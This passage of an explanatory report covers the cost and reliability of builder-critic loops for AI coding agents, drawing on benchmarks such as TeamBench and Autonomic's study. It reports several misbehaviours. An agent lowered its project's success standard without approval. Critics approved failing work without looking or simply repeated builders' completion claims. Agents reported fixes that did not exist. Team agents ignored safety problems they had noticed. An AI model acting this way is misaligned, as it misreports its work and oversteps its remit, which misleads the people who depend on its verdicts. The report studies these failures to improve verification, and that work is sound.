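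After a failed check, the execution team receives the verifier's report and half the previous number of cycles, rounded down. A milestone that starts with eight cycles can therefore have repair rounds of four, two and one, for a total of at most 15 cycles. Under this rule, the total is always less than twice the original limit. If the milestone still fails, the first manager has to plan again. Lyu and colleagues chose halving as a simple way to control costs and do not claim that it is the best schedule.

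They ran the system on four projects, using Claude models and no human guidance after the initial description:

| Project | Milestones | Verification checks | Rejected | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of an Apple processor | 12 | 19 | 5.3% | 49.1 | $527 |
| Database engine | 4 | 4 | 0% | 2.6 | $33 |
| LaTeX document compiler | 95 | 97 | 18.6% | 62.9 | $700 |
| Python interpreter | 53 | 27 | 0% | 27.8 | $261 |

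The four projects cost $1,521 and took 142 hours, or about $11 an hour. The Bun port cost about $625 an hour, with far more agents working at once. On average, planning accounted for about 10% of TheBotCompany's costs and the workers for about 71%. The workers' share includes workers that helped with verification, so the cost of verification alone is unknown.

The percentages come from 19 rejections in 147 checks, 18 of them in the LaTeX project. The database and the interpreter had exact tests that the builders could aim for, so the verifier had little to reject. The simulator and the LaTeX compiler had to gradually approach a target, so an improvement in one place could make another worse. Lyu and colleagues recommend spending more on verification for projects of this kind. Their evidence is limited because the database had only four checks and each project ran once.

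A low rejection rate also doesn't prove that the accepted work was correct. In the interpreter project, the work for one completed milestone broke the work for an earlier one, although the verifier had rejected nothing.

### What TheBotCompany's verifier caught and missed

The LaTeX project's description specified PDF files identical to those of existing software. The strategy manager decided that this was impossible and replaced the requirement with a measure of how closely the pages matched, pixel by pixel. The change was sensible, but an agent had lowered the standard for its own project without asking anyone. In a commercial project, a person should approve such a change.

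By milestone 92, the pages of one test document matched to 97.88%. The manager then proposed a new way of aligning section headings. The verifier approved the change because the unit tests passed, but it did not check the page match, which was the measure of success. The full page comparison later showed that the match had dropped to 97.51%. The strategy manager noticed the drop while planning the next milestone, the team undid the change, and the score recovered.

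At milestone 95, the manager tried almost the same idea with a different line height. This time the verifier found that the match had fallen to 97.31% and rejected the change. The manager then ended the project, with an average match of 99.21% across all the test documents.

The team kept a list of failed approaches to avoid repeating them. The list already included this alignment method, but only for paragraphs, so the manager treated headings as a new case. Recording why the method failed might have prevented the first attempt on headings.

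As with Bun, there was no run without the verifier for comparison. The rejections show that the verifier stopped some faulty work, but the builders might have found the same faults later without it. Lyu and colleagues also compared the whole system with a single agent on a benchmark, which a later section covers.

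## What a critic costs in tokens, money and time

The Bun port's $165,000 bill covered builders, critics and fixers together, and nobody has published the critics' share. Smaller experiments separate these costs, and in several of them the builder's response to criticism cost at least as much as the criticism itself.

### The parts of a round

The critic has to read the requirements and the code, then run tests or operate the program. If it finds faults, the builder rereads its files, repairs the code and tests the repairs. One agent usually waits while the other works, so each step also lengthens the run. In Anthropic's music workstation build, the critic's three checks cost $10.39, and the two rounds of repairs they led to cost $42.77.

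Long conversations are expensive because the harness sends the model the whole history again at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. The first step processes 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and a run of n steps processes this many in total:

1,000 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

A 20-step run processes 210,000 tokens. If criticism extends the same conversation to 40 steps, the total is 820,000, almost four times as many. A fresh builder could do the last 20 steps with another 210,000 tokens, plus whatever it had to read to catch up.

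Most of that repeated text is cached input, for which providers charge less. At the prices Zhang and colleagues list for seven coding models, cached input costs between a twelfth and a quarter as much as new input, while output costs two to four times as much as new input. Two runs with the same number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts.

Zhang and colleagues kept costs down by using a cheap critic in a fresh context. Qwen3.7-Plus costs about a sixth as much per token of new input as Qwen3.7-Max, one of the builders. They tried four versions of the critic on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the loop cost 13% to 25% more than the builder alone, including repairs, and raised success rates by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, it cost 0% to 4% more and raised success rates by 3.9 to 6.6 points.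 Giving the critic the builder's full trace raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% without consistently improving the results.

Making the builder recheck its own work was more expensive. When the harness rejected the builder's first signal that it had finished, runs on Terminal-Bench cost 1.60 to 1.76 times the baseline and scored 2.1 to 6.0 points higher. In one version, the builder typically took another 12 to 19 steps, each billed at the builder's higher price with its long history still in context.

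Time limits some runs more than money does. On one task, the critic confirmed that GLM-5.2's program did not clean up properly after a cancellation, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the builder could finish a repair. A harness with a deadline should start the check early enough to leave time for repairs. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, having Opus 4.7 review GPT-5.5's drafts multiplied the cost by 2.3 and the time by 2.9.

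### Extra cost per additional correct result

Let K be the average cost of criticism per task, and R the average cost of the builder's extra work. Dividing their sum by the change in the pass rate gives the price of each additional success:

extra cost per additional correct result = (K + R) ÷ [(1 − p)F − pB]

As before, p is the pass rate before review, F the fix rate and B the break rate.

The cost of each additional correct program rises steeply as the builder improves. Suppose review and repair add $0.25 per task, and F is 78.8% and B is 6.0%, the rates measured for Opus 4.7 on GPT-5.5's drafts. Each additional correct program then costs about $1.30 if the builder's initial pass rate is 70%, $2.30 if it is 80% and $10 if it is 90%. Above the 93% threshold calculated earlier, review and repair would lower the pass rate.

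*Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, uses an average cost instead:

cost per solved problem = (T + λV) ÷ A

T is the average number of tokens generated per problem, V is the average number of calls to the verifier, λ is the number of tokens each call is counted as, and A is the success rate. This measure is convenient for comparing complete systems, but it can hide how many extra tokens and verifier calls the last improvement required.

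The difference is visible in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with more rounds and more critics on Terminal-Bench. The last two columns follow from their figures:

| Setup | Success rate | Cost per trial | Average cost per success | Extra cost per additional success, compared with one critic and one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | $0.75 | – |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | $0.93 | $4.80 |
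| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | $1.16 | $8.80 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 | $0.93 | $7.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 | $0.94 | $4.80 |

Going from two rounds to four cost $0.16 more per trial and solved another 0.5% of the tasks, or about $32 per additional success. Adding the first critic increased the cost per trial by 13% to 25%, or $0.05 to $0.09, and raised the success rate by 5.9 points, so each additional success cost only roughly $0.90 to $1.60.

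Criticism cost about $0.14 per trial with either four critics or four rounds. The builder cost less with four critics ($0.48) than with four rounds ($0.63) because the harness combined the critics' findings before sending them to the builder. Independent critics can also run at the same time, which shortens the wait.

These are averages over seven builders. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's success rate from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

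### The agent-orchestrator benchmark

Autonomic's *agent-orchestrator-benchmark* (June 2026) measures what drives token use in a builder-critic loop. The task was to write a Python calculator in three phases, one each for splitting a typed expression into numbers and symbols, working out the order of operations, and computing the answer. Each phase had four to six conditions for the critic to check.

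Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its own copy of the project, and they exchanged claims and verdicts through git. Autonomic collected five successful runs for each of six variants and replaced the few that failed. Autonomic's *Findings* gives these medians:

| Variant | When the critic checked | Tokens | Change from standard pair | Commits | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
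| Builder alone | Never | 2.77 million | −79% | 5 | 426 |
| Pair with short prompts | After each phase | 9.77 million | −25% | 15 | 367 |
| Pair with less context | After each phase | 10.12 million | −22% | 14 | 400 |
| Pair with one late review | After the whole build | 12.89 million | −1% | 12 | 425 |
| Standard pair | After each phase | 13.04 million | – | 14 | 449 |
| Pair with less context and frequent checks | After each condition | 13.41 million | +3% | 28 | 390 |

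The standard pair used 4.7 times as many tokens as the builder alone, partly because the builder itself used more than twice as many when paired with a critic. In *Builder-solo example*, mfowler (2026) reports that the critic accounted for 45% to 53% of a pair's tokens. That would be 5.9 to 6.9 million tokens for the critic and 6.1 to 7.2 million for the builder, compared with 2.77 million for a builder working alone. The split is approximate because mfowler gave the percentages before all the runs were complete.

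Autonomic did not break down the builder's additional tokens. A builder in a pair has to submit its work, read the verdict and respond, and each step processes the accumulated context again. In notes on early trials, Autonomic (2026) reported that rereading cached context used the most tokens. Cached tokens are cheap, so the pair's bill may have been less than 4.7 times as large.

Carrying less context was the most effective way to save tokens. The agents summarised their history at each checkpoint, read the latest changes instead of the whole project, and loaded fewer files. They used 22% fewer tokens with the same number of commits. An early comparison of single runs had suggested a saving of 45%, but when Autonomic ran the same variant again, the variant used 9.27 million tokens instead of 5.96 million. An apparent saving based on one run of each design can easily be due to chance.

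**Short prompts** saved slightly more than carrying less context did, but the agents wrote about 25% fewer tests. The compressed prompts had lost the instructions to try to break the software and to show the output of each check. Autonomic attributes about a third of the saving to the missing tests. Without that part, short prompts would have saved about 17%, which is less than the saving from reduced context.

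Reviewing only once, at the end, reduced the total by just 1%. Autonomic expected this to be the cheapest arrangement, but the critic then had to verify the whole calculator at once, including how its parts worked together. The builder's work also got no independent check until then, when faults are usually harder to repair.

Autonomic concludes that the frequency of checks hardly affects cost, but the pair that checked most often also carried less context, so it should be compared with the other pair that carried less context. Between those two, checking after every condition used 13.41 million tokens, about a third more than the 10.12 million for checking after every phase. On this evidence, one check per phase is a reasonable default, and more frequent checks need to catch enough early faults to justify the extra tokens.

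Across 28 successful runs, token use rose with duration (correlation of 0.83) and with the number of commits (0.79), but not with lines of code (−0.04). Every run built the same calculator, so the last figure is weak evidence about larger programs.

The study did not measure the critic's effect on quality. All six variants, including the one with no critic, produced calculators that behaved identically on 24 test expressions, so we can't calculate a cost per additional correct result. Autonomic chose a clear, self-contained task that a builder could check reliably alone, and a critic might catch more on a vague one. The study was also a small test by practitioners, with one task, one model and one harness. The 4.7-fold increase shows how large the overhead can be, but other projects should expect a different number.

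### One reviewer compared with many

Dividing a review among specialists multiplies token use again. In the team of 18 agents that Li and colleagues tested in November 2026, each agent made one call to write a comment, another to check that it fitted the agent's speciality, and a third to clean it up. Another model then filtered and combined the comments. The agents therefore read much of the same material dozens of times, while the single agent with the combined prompt read it once.

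Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to review 328 Java patches, and model judges graded the comments:

| Reviewer | Tokens per review | Fully accurate | Requested a useful change | Clarity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 18 specialists | 47,222 | 48.6% | 89.3% | 7.97 |
| One agent, combined prompt | 1,610 | 55.8% | 94.7% | 8.68 |
| Team with analysis tools | 35,031 | 74.9% | 79.6% | 8.22 |
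| One agent with the same tools | 3,667 | 63.6% | 97.8% | 8.61 |

The 18 specialists used 29 times as many tokens as the single agent and did worse on all three measures. The team with tools used almost ten times as many tokens as the single agent it was compared with. It wrote more reviews that were fully accurate, but each additional one took about 278,000 tokens. The team's reviews were also less likely to request a useful change, and slightly fewer were at least partly accurate (85.9%, compared with 89.3% for the single agent).

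Another model then revised the patches in response to the reviews. A judge counted an average of 1.64 problems with what the code did after the specialists' reviews, compared with 0.94 after the single agent's reviews. The judge's counts agreed only moderately with two human programmers' counts, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Li and colleagues didn't test a setup without a reviewer, so their results can help decide how many reviewers to use but not whether to use one at all.

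### Calling a verifier only when it is likely to pay

A harness can also save money by using a cheap signal to decide when work needs a closer look. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested this in October 2026 with a small model that judges the builder's next action, such as a command or an edit. The process has four steps:

1. The builder proposes an action.
2. The verifier gives it a score from 0 to 1, according to how likely it is to advance the task.
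3. If the score is high enough, the harness carries out the action.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the builder proposes alternatives, and the harness carries out the one with the highest score.

The verifier runs on Qwen3.5-4B. To train it, Zou and colleagues collected alternative actions at points in successful runs, carried them out to see what happened, and had GPT-5.6 score them. They then tested it on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified:

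| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% | 1.00× | 72.60% | 1.00× |
| Trained verifier, selected steps | 77.20% | 1.09× | 74.27% | 1.13× |
| Untrained small verifier, every step | 76.40% | 2.26× | 72.53% | 2.03× |
| Builder's own model, every step | 75.27% | 3.35× | 72.67% | 3.99× |
| Builder's own model, choice of three whole runs | 75.85% | 3.50× | 74.30% | 4.19× |

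The trained verifier triggered requests for alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. Compared with using the builder's own model at every step, this cut the total cost by 67% for MiniMax and 72% for DeepSeek, without reducing the share of issues solved. Choosing among three whole DeepSeek runs did only 0.03 points better and cost almost four times as much.

The improvement over having no verifier is less certain. MiniMax gained 1.73 points, but its results without a verifier had a spread of 1.40 points between runs. Zou and colleagues also chose MiniMax's threshold using 202 of the test issues, which may have inflated its result, though they did not retune the threshold for DeepSeek. They count the small verifier as free because it runs locally, so a team would have to add its own hardware costs.

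Zou and colleagues give a formula for the cost of checking individual steps. With the prices in their example and three candidate actions per checked step, it reduces to the following, where 1 is the cost of a run with no verifier:

- With a free verifier: (1 − z)(1 + 0.72c)
- With the builder's own model as the verifier: (1 − z)(1 + 1.92c)

Checking every step breaks even only if better choices shorten the run by 42% with a free verifier, or by 66% when the builder's own model does the checking. The largest measured reduction was 19%. If the harness checks 5% of steps, a reduction of 3% is enough with the free verifier, and 9% with the builder's model.

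Which steps the verifier checked mattered more than how many. In single-trial runs with MiniMax, the builder solved 75.0% of issues at 1.39 times the baseline cost when the verifier checked every fifth step. When the verifier checked only as the builder was finishing, which covered 4% of steps, the builder solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the baseline cost. The share solved fell to about 70% when the builder knew about the verifier and had to offer it varied alternatives, apparently because this disrupted the builder's usual way of working.

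A builder-critic loop can apply the same idea by running the cheapest checks first, although this verifier picks actions rather than criticising finished software. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) gives example relative costs of 1 for a syntax check, 2 for the public tests, 5 for a model's judgment, 10 for generating a solution and 90 for a full verification. At those costs, the harness can run many cheap checks before it requests a full verification.

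Even a cheap critic has to distinguish correct work from incorrect work. The paper measures this as the chance that a critic passes correct work minus the chance that it passes incorrect work, which equals 1 minus the sum of the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates. A critic that scores 0 is equally likely to pass either, so any money spent on it is wasted. Hu and Chong's trained critic would score 0.49, and the models in Farrag's experiment would score 0.93.

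### Cost multiples in published systems

The multiples in this table compare each system with the builder alone unless the table gives another baseline. Because the baselines differ and some multiples measure money while others measure tokens, they can't be used to rank the systems. The lowest multiples come from systems with a cheap critic or a verifier that the harness seldom calls. Systems with long reviews or several rounds of building have higher multiples. For example, Adversarial Review used 4.5 times as many tokens as one agent.

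| System | Model | Date | Cost multiple | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, game maker with planner and critic | Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 22× money | A playable game instead of a broken one, one run each |
| Anthropic, music workstation, compared with stopping after the first build | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 1.7× money | Repairs to unfinished features, no score |
| Autonomic, standard pair | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 4.7× tokens | Not measured |
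| Qiu and Gill, Adversarial Review | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August 2026 | 4.5× tokens | 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, 10 on LiveCodeBench |
| Xiang and colleagues, review by Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 2.3× money | 18.1 points |
| Xiang and colleagues, self-review | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.6× money | 12.9 points |
| Xiang and colleagues, review by GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 1.7× money | A loss of 8.6 points |
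| Zhang and colleagues, cheap critic on Terminal-Bench | Seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max | October 2026 | 1.13–1.25× money | 5.9–9.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, cheap critic on SWE-bench Verified | The same seven models | October 2026 | 1.00–1.04× money | 3.9–6.6 points |
| Zou and colleagues, verifier on selected steps | MiniMax-M2.7 | October 2026 | 1.09× money | 1.7 points |
| Zou and colleagues, verifier on selected steps | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | October 2026 | 1.13× money | 1.7 points |
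| Li and colleagues, 18 reviewers compared with one | GPT-4o-mini | November 2026 | 29× tokens | None; 7.2 points fewer fully accurate reviews |
| Li and colleagues, reviewers with tools compared with one | GPT-4o-mini | November 2026 | 9.6× tokens | 11.3 points more fully accurate reviews, but 18.2 points fewer that requested a useful change |

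## When the critic's verdict is wrong

A critic that approves faulty software adds cost without protection. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often this happens in teams whose agents cannot do each other's jobs. The benchmark has 851 task templates. Of these, 650 come from bug reports on open-source projects such as Django and NumPy, and Kim and colleagues wrote 161. The rest cover data science and responses to system failures.

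### Separate permissions for each role

Each team has a planner, a builder and a critic. Every agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files it may use:

| | Planner | Builder | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Reads them | No access | Reads them |
| Code | No access | Reads and edits it | Reads it |
| Commands and tests | Cannot run them | Runs them | Cannot run them, but reads the builder's logs |
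| Final verdict | No access | No access | Writes it |

The builder works from a short brief and the planner's messages, so requirements can get lost. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements on average, but only 24% appeared in the builder's commands and their output. A builder can meet a requirement without using its exact words, so the 24% is a minimum.

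The critic also has a harder job than the critics in g3 or Anthropic's application builder, because it can't operate the software. To verify that a test passed, it has to find the result in the builder's logs.

To measure what each role contributes, Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks under five conditions:

| Condition | Agents | Who sees the full requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent with every permission | That agent |
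| Restricted | One agent with the builder's permissions | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner, builder and critic | Planner and critic |
| No planner | Builder and critic | Critic |
| No critic | Planner and builder | Planner |

A script then grades the software with a fixed set of checks that the agents cannot see. The partial score is the share of checks that the software satisfies, and a pass requires all of them. By default, the script also checks that the run ended with a valid sign-off file, so software that satisfies every other check can still fail because that file is missing or invalid. Kim and colleagues counted such runs as passes in their main ranking of models.

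### How often critics approved failing work

To compare critics, Kim and colleagues assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three roles in all 27 possible combinations. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times, for a total of 2,025 runs. In 1,083 of them the critic gave a verdict:

| Critic | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
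| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

The other 942 runs have no verdict because the harness failed, time ran out or the critic never finished its turn. The 49.4% figure leaves them out. Kim and colleagues also give a lower figure, which counts all 942 as failing work that the critic rejected:

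384 ÷ (778 + 942) = 22.3%

The first figure is the better measure of a critic's judgment. The second estimates how much failing work is accepted when the harness treats a missing verdict as a rejection. It is a poor measure of judgment because a critic that crashed on every task would have a false-acceptance rate of 0%.

The share of approvals that are wrong matters more to someone receiving the software. The critics approved 669 pieces of work, and 384 of those (57%) failed the grader. Before the verdict, 72% of the work was failing, so an approval raised the chance that the work would pass only from 28% to 43%.

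Subtracting both error rates from 1, as in the previous section, gives 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.40 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was almost as likely to approve failing work as passing work.

Some of the disagreements may be due to grader errors. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the grader accepts a known correct solution for only 58 of the 90 tasks in their main ranking. On 57 tasks that passed a closer audit, the false-acceptance rate was lower but still high, at 38.7%.

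People did no better in a small trial. Eleven three-person teams worked under the same permissions, and the human critics approved all 11 submissions. When Kim and colleagues regraded the submissions, none passed every check, although several came close and the researchers could not fully reproduce one of the tests. Having to approve software without running it may therefore make both human and AI critics more likely to accept faulty work.

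Other critics make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models reviewing chip designs missed only 28 of 504 real bugs but rejected about 22% of the correct designs. Farrag's reviewers also accepted very few faulty programs. Those reviewers each judged a single piece of code, while TeamBench's critics had to check a whole project and could see the builder's report of success. That probably explains much of the difference, but the experiments also used different models and instructions.

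### Results with and without a critic

In a separate study of 155 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash filled every role. Removing the critic raised the team's mean partial score by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a planner to a builder and critic raised it by 2.4 points. The full team did better than a solo agent on 68 tasks. Its mean score was 0.5 points higher, but the difference was not significant.

Gemini 3 Flash was bad at telling good work from bad in the other experiment, so it's unsurprising that using it as the critic made the results worse. A builder that acts on such a critic's objections will often change the wrong thing. This is a good reason not to use that model as a critic in this arrangement, but it doesn't show that a better critic would also do harm.

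Kim and colleagues then sorted the tasks into five equal groups by the solo agent's score. The full team gained 15.7 points in the lowest group and 8.8 in the next, but lost 6.8 to 10.1 points in the other three.

The team helped, for example, on a project in three programming languages that would not build because its tools expected different folder layouts. Only the requirements specified the correct layout. The solo agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the project and scored 0.45. In the full team, the planner relayed the correct layout, the critic rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the final version scored 1.00.

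On a Django bug in the code that combines database queries, the team scored 0.33 without a critic and 0.25 with one. The critic asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the builder broke an existing test while adding it, much as the builder did in the widened Astropy patch.

The pattern across the five groups agrees with the fix and break formula, since good drafts leave a critic less to fix and more to break. But chance probably exaggerates the pattern. A task can land in the lowest group because the solo agent had an unlucky run, and any second attempt would then tend to score higher. The reverse is true of lucky runs in the highest group. Researchers could remove this effect by sorting the tasks by one set of solo runs and comparing the team with a second set.

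### Three recurring faults

Kim and colleagues examined the 384 false acceptances and found three recurring faults, though they did not report how common each one was.

**Approving without looking** was most common with Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the critic gives a short approval, often a single line, without opening the builder's test results. The harness can prevent this by rejecting any verdict that doesn't cite evidence, such as a test result or a line of code, for every acceptance criterion. It can also check the logs to confirm that the critic opened the files it cites.

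*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested a related rule on TeamBench tasks with a newer model, gpt-6-sol. The harness accepted an approval only after the check visible to the agents passed on a rerun. On a task that involved writing tests from a specification, bad sign-offs fell from five of five runs to two of five. The harness also enforced a limit on commands, so the rerun may not explain the whole drop. A rerun also can't catch a missing requirement that the visible check doesn't cover.

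**Repeating the builder's claim** means that the critic restates the builder's report that the work is complete without comparing the software with the requirements. This was most frequent with Gemini 3 Flash. Unlike the false consensus described earlier, it happens without any argument between the agents. The simplest remedy is to withhold the builder's summary until the critic has recorded its own findings. The critic should still get the original test output, because it may have no other evidence that the software runs.

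A program can check some of the builder's claims before the critic sees them. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a check of ten fixes that agents had reported as done. Eight of the reports gave enough detail to verify. For four of those eight, the program could not find the named code, the place that should use it, or both in the stated file. A search of the whole project found the code for eight of the ten fixes, so some agents may only have named the wrong file. A check like this costs almost nothing, but ten reports are too few to estimate how often agents make false claims.

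A critic that **rewrites the code instead of judging it** ends up approving its own work. The signs in the logs are an attempt by the critic to edit a project file, or a change to the files between the builder's submission and the verdict. Giving the critic read-only access or a disposable copy of the project, as described earlier, keeps its edits out of the software.

Kim and colleagues compared enforced permissions with roles defined only in the prompts, on 25 tasks with models from three companies. Critics tried to edit the code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with enforced permissions. The pass rates were 42.7% and 40.5% respectively, which did not differ significantly, so read-only access didn't improve the software. Its benefit is that the agent approving the code did not write it.

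### Why a reanalysis favours the critic

In November 2026, Heng reanalysed TeamBench's published runs and came to a different conclusion about the critic's value. Removing the critic lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 percentage points. The data covered six models and 28 tasks, and 164 model-task pairs had results under all five conditions. The two results are based on different models and measures, and may also treat missing sign-offs differently.

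The 155-task study used only Gemini 3 Flash. Kim and colleagues also tested other models on 90 tasks, and the critic's effect varied widely. These are the pass rates when one model filled every role:

| Model | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 28.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.6% | 27.8% |
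| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.8% | 6.7% |

For the first five models, the critic's effect ranges from a gain of four tasks to a loss of six. The last two rows, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, look suspicious because both models did much better as single agents without the full requirements (31.1% and 27.8%) than with them (12.2% and 7.8%). Withholding the requirements should not help that much, so the harness may have ended or recorded some of these runs incorrectly. Including these two models in an average would make critics look far more useful than they do in the other five rows.

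The two figures also use different measures, which can move in opposite directions. Removing the critic raised the partial score by 5.5 points, whereas Heng's figure is a pass rate. Suppose ten programs each satisfy 90% of their checks, giving a mean partial score of 0.90 and a pass rate of 0%. If a critic's reports lead the builder to fix two programs completely but damage the other eight, leaving them at 80%, the mean score falls to 0.84 while the pass rate rises to 20%.

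Missing sign-offs also make the pass rates harder to compare. In a full team, the critic is responsible for writing the sign-off, while solo agents often forgot to write one. Under the default grading in Heng's data, the full team passed 35.4% of the time and the solo agent 15.9%. When Heng ignored failures caused only by the sign-off, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. A team without a critic has no agent assigned to write the sign-off, so the same problem may inflate the 11-to-12-point figure, but Heng does not report by how much.

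The full team also used more computation than the smaller ones, and Heng calls the reanalysis descriptive, not causal. Neither headline figure is a good estimate of what a critic will do for another team. The variation between models is more useful, because it means a team has to test the particular critic it plans to use.

### Agents that check less when others share the job

Adding agents can also make each one less careful. People in a group are less likely to act on a problem when someone else could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tests for the same behaviour in AI agents by comparing a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model.

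In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average to $1,445 even if it discharged everyone else. The agents could therefore meet the safety requirement or the cost limit, but not both.

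Teams chose less safe programs than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On the second task, recommending news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

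To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 read the logs and look for three behaviours: running the complete program on real data, noticing that the program missed patients, and trying to fix the problem. Sonnet had to support each finding with a quotation from the log. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than a single agent. Agents that noticed a problem but didn't fix it left it to someone else, argued that it needed no fix, or said nothing.

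Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. The table gives the change in safety score compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged over the five models. The middle column shows what remains after accounting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing:

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | Sepsis task, remaining difference | News task |
|---|---|---|---|
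| Single agent | +24.1 | +3.9 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +6.4 | +1.5 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +14.4 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +12.0 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, and was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, most of the lead's benefit disappears after accounting for the three behaviours, which suggests that the lead helped by getting someone to test the program and fix it. The written specification also helped, probably by making each coder more cautious, but it did not change how often agents tested. Using both the lead and the specification was the most reliable.

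The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, a share that was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues also observed these behaviours without controlling them, so something else could have caused both the testing and the safer programs.

Several more obvious arrangements did not reliably help. Giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review each other and having the manager review everything all failed to close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible nor requiring them to report concerns to the manager worked reliably.

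These reviewers approved the coders' work one part at a time. In a builder-critic loop, someone also has to test the complete product, and the builder's instructions should say that this remains its job even though a critic will check the result. A safety lead with permission to edit would be a bad critic, for the reason given above, so it makes more sense to give that responsibility to a builder and keep the critic separate. This advice is an inference, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested larger teams rather than a single builder with a single critic, and all their models came from Anthropic.

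### Auditing a critic

The most direct way to audit a critic is to give it work whose faults the team already knows. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes and tests automatic verifiers, suggests what the test set should contain:

- a correct solution, which the critic should accept
- a different but equally correct solution, which it should also accept
- the unchanged project, which it should reject
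- near-misses, each with one important fault, which it should reject

Near-misses are the most important cases in a critic's test set. *Veritas* includes an audit of the official checkers for a benchmark of customer-service agents. The checkers got every case right on 89 tasks. On another 33, they rejected a run in which the agent had done nothing, but accepted at least one near-miss. A test set with only obvious failures would not have revealed the problem.

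An audit like this can take little human time. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested an AI auditor on 12 correct pieces of work and 12 matching versions with planted defects. A person needed about an hour to check the test material. The auditor found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 correct versions. The test must include correct versions because a critic that rejected everything would have found all 12 defects.

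Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty, however. If a critic catches all n planted faults, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 14% for 20 faults and 5% for 60.

Planted faults also tend to be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, the models missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs but 28 of 504 real ones in the same designs. A better test is to undo one of the project's old bug fixes and see whether the critic finds the bug. The team can also include faults that its own builders tend to produce, such as the empty functions in the Bun port.

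An auditor checking a grader should not see the grader's verdict first. Kim and colleagues asked three models to judge 285 TeamBench runs to check the grader. When the models could see the grader's verdict, their agreement with each other was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without it, their agreement fell to 0.07, and Gemini 3 Flash passed 53% of the runs, although the grader had passed only 14%. The models had mostly been copying the verdict, so their agreement was not evidence that the grader was right.

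Once the critic is in use, the harness should count missing verdicts separately from approvals and rejections. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a report whose pass rate included only checks that returned a result, so checks that never ran were left out of the total. In the same project, an audit stopped running without registering a failure. A person should also inspect a random sample of the critic's approvals, because a false acceptance can otherwise go unnoticed until a user finds the fault.

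## Testing the loop against a single model

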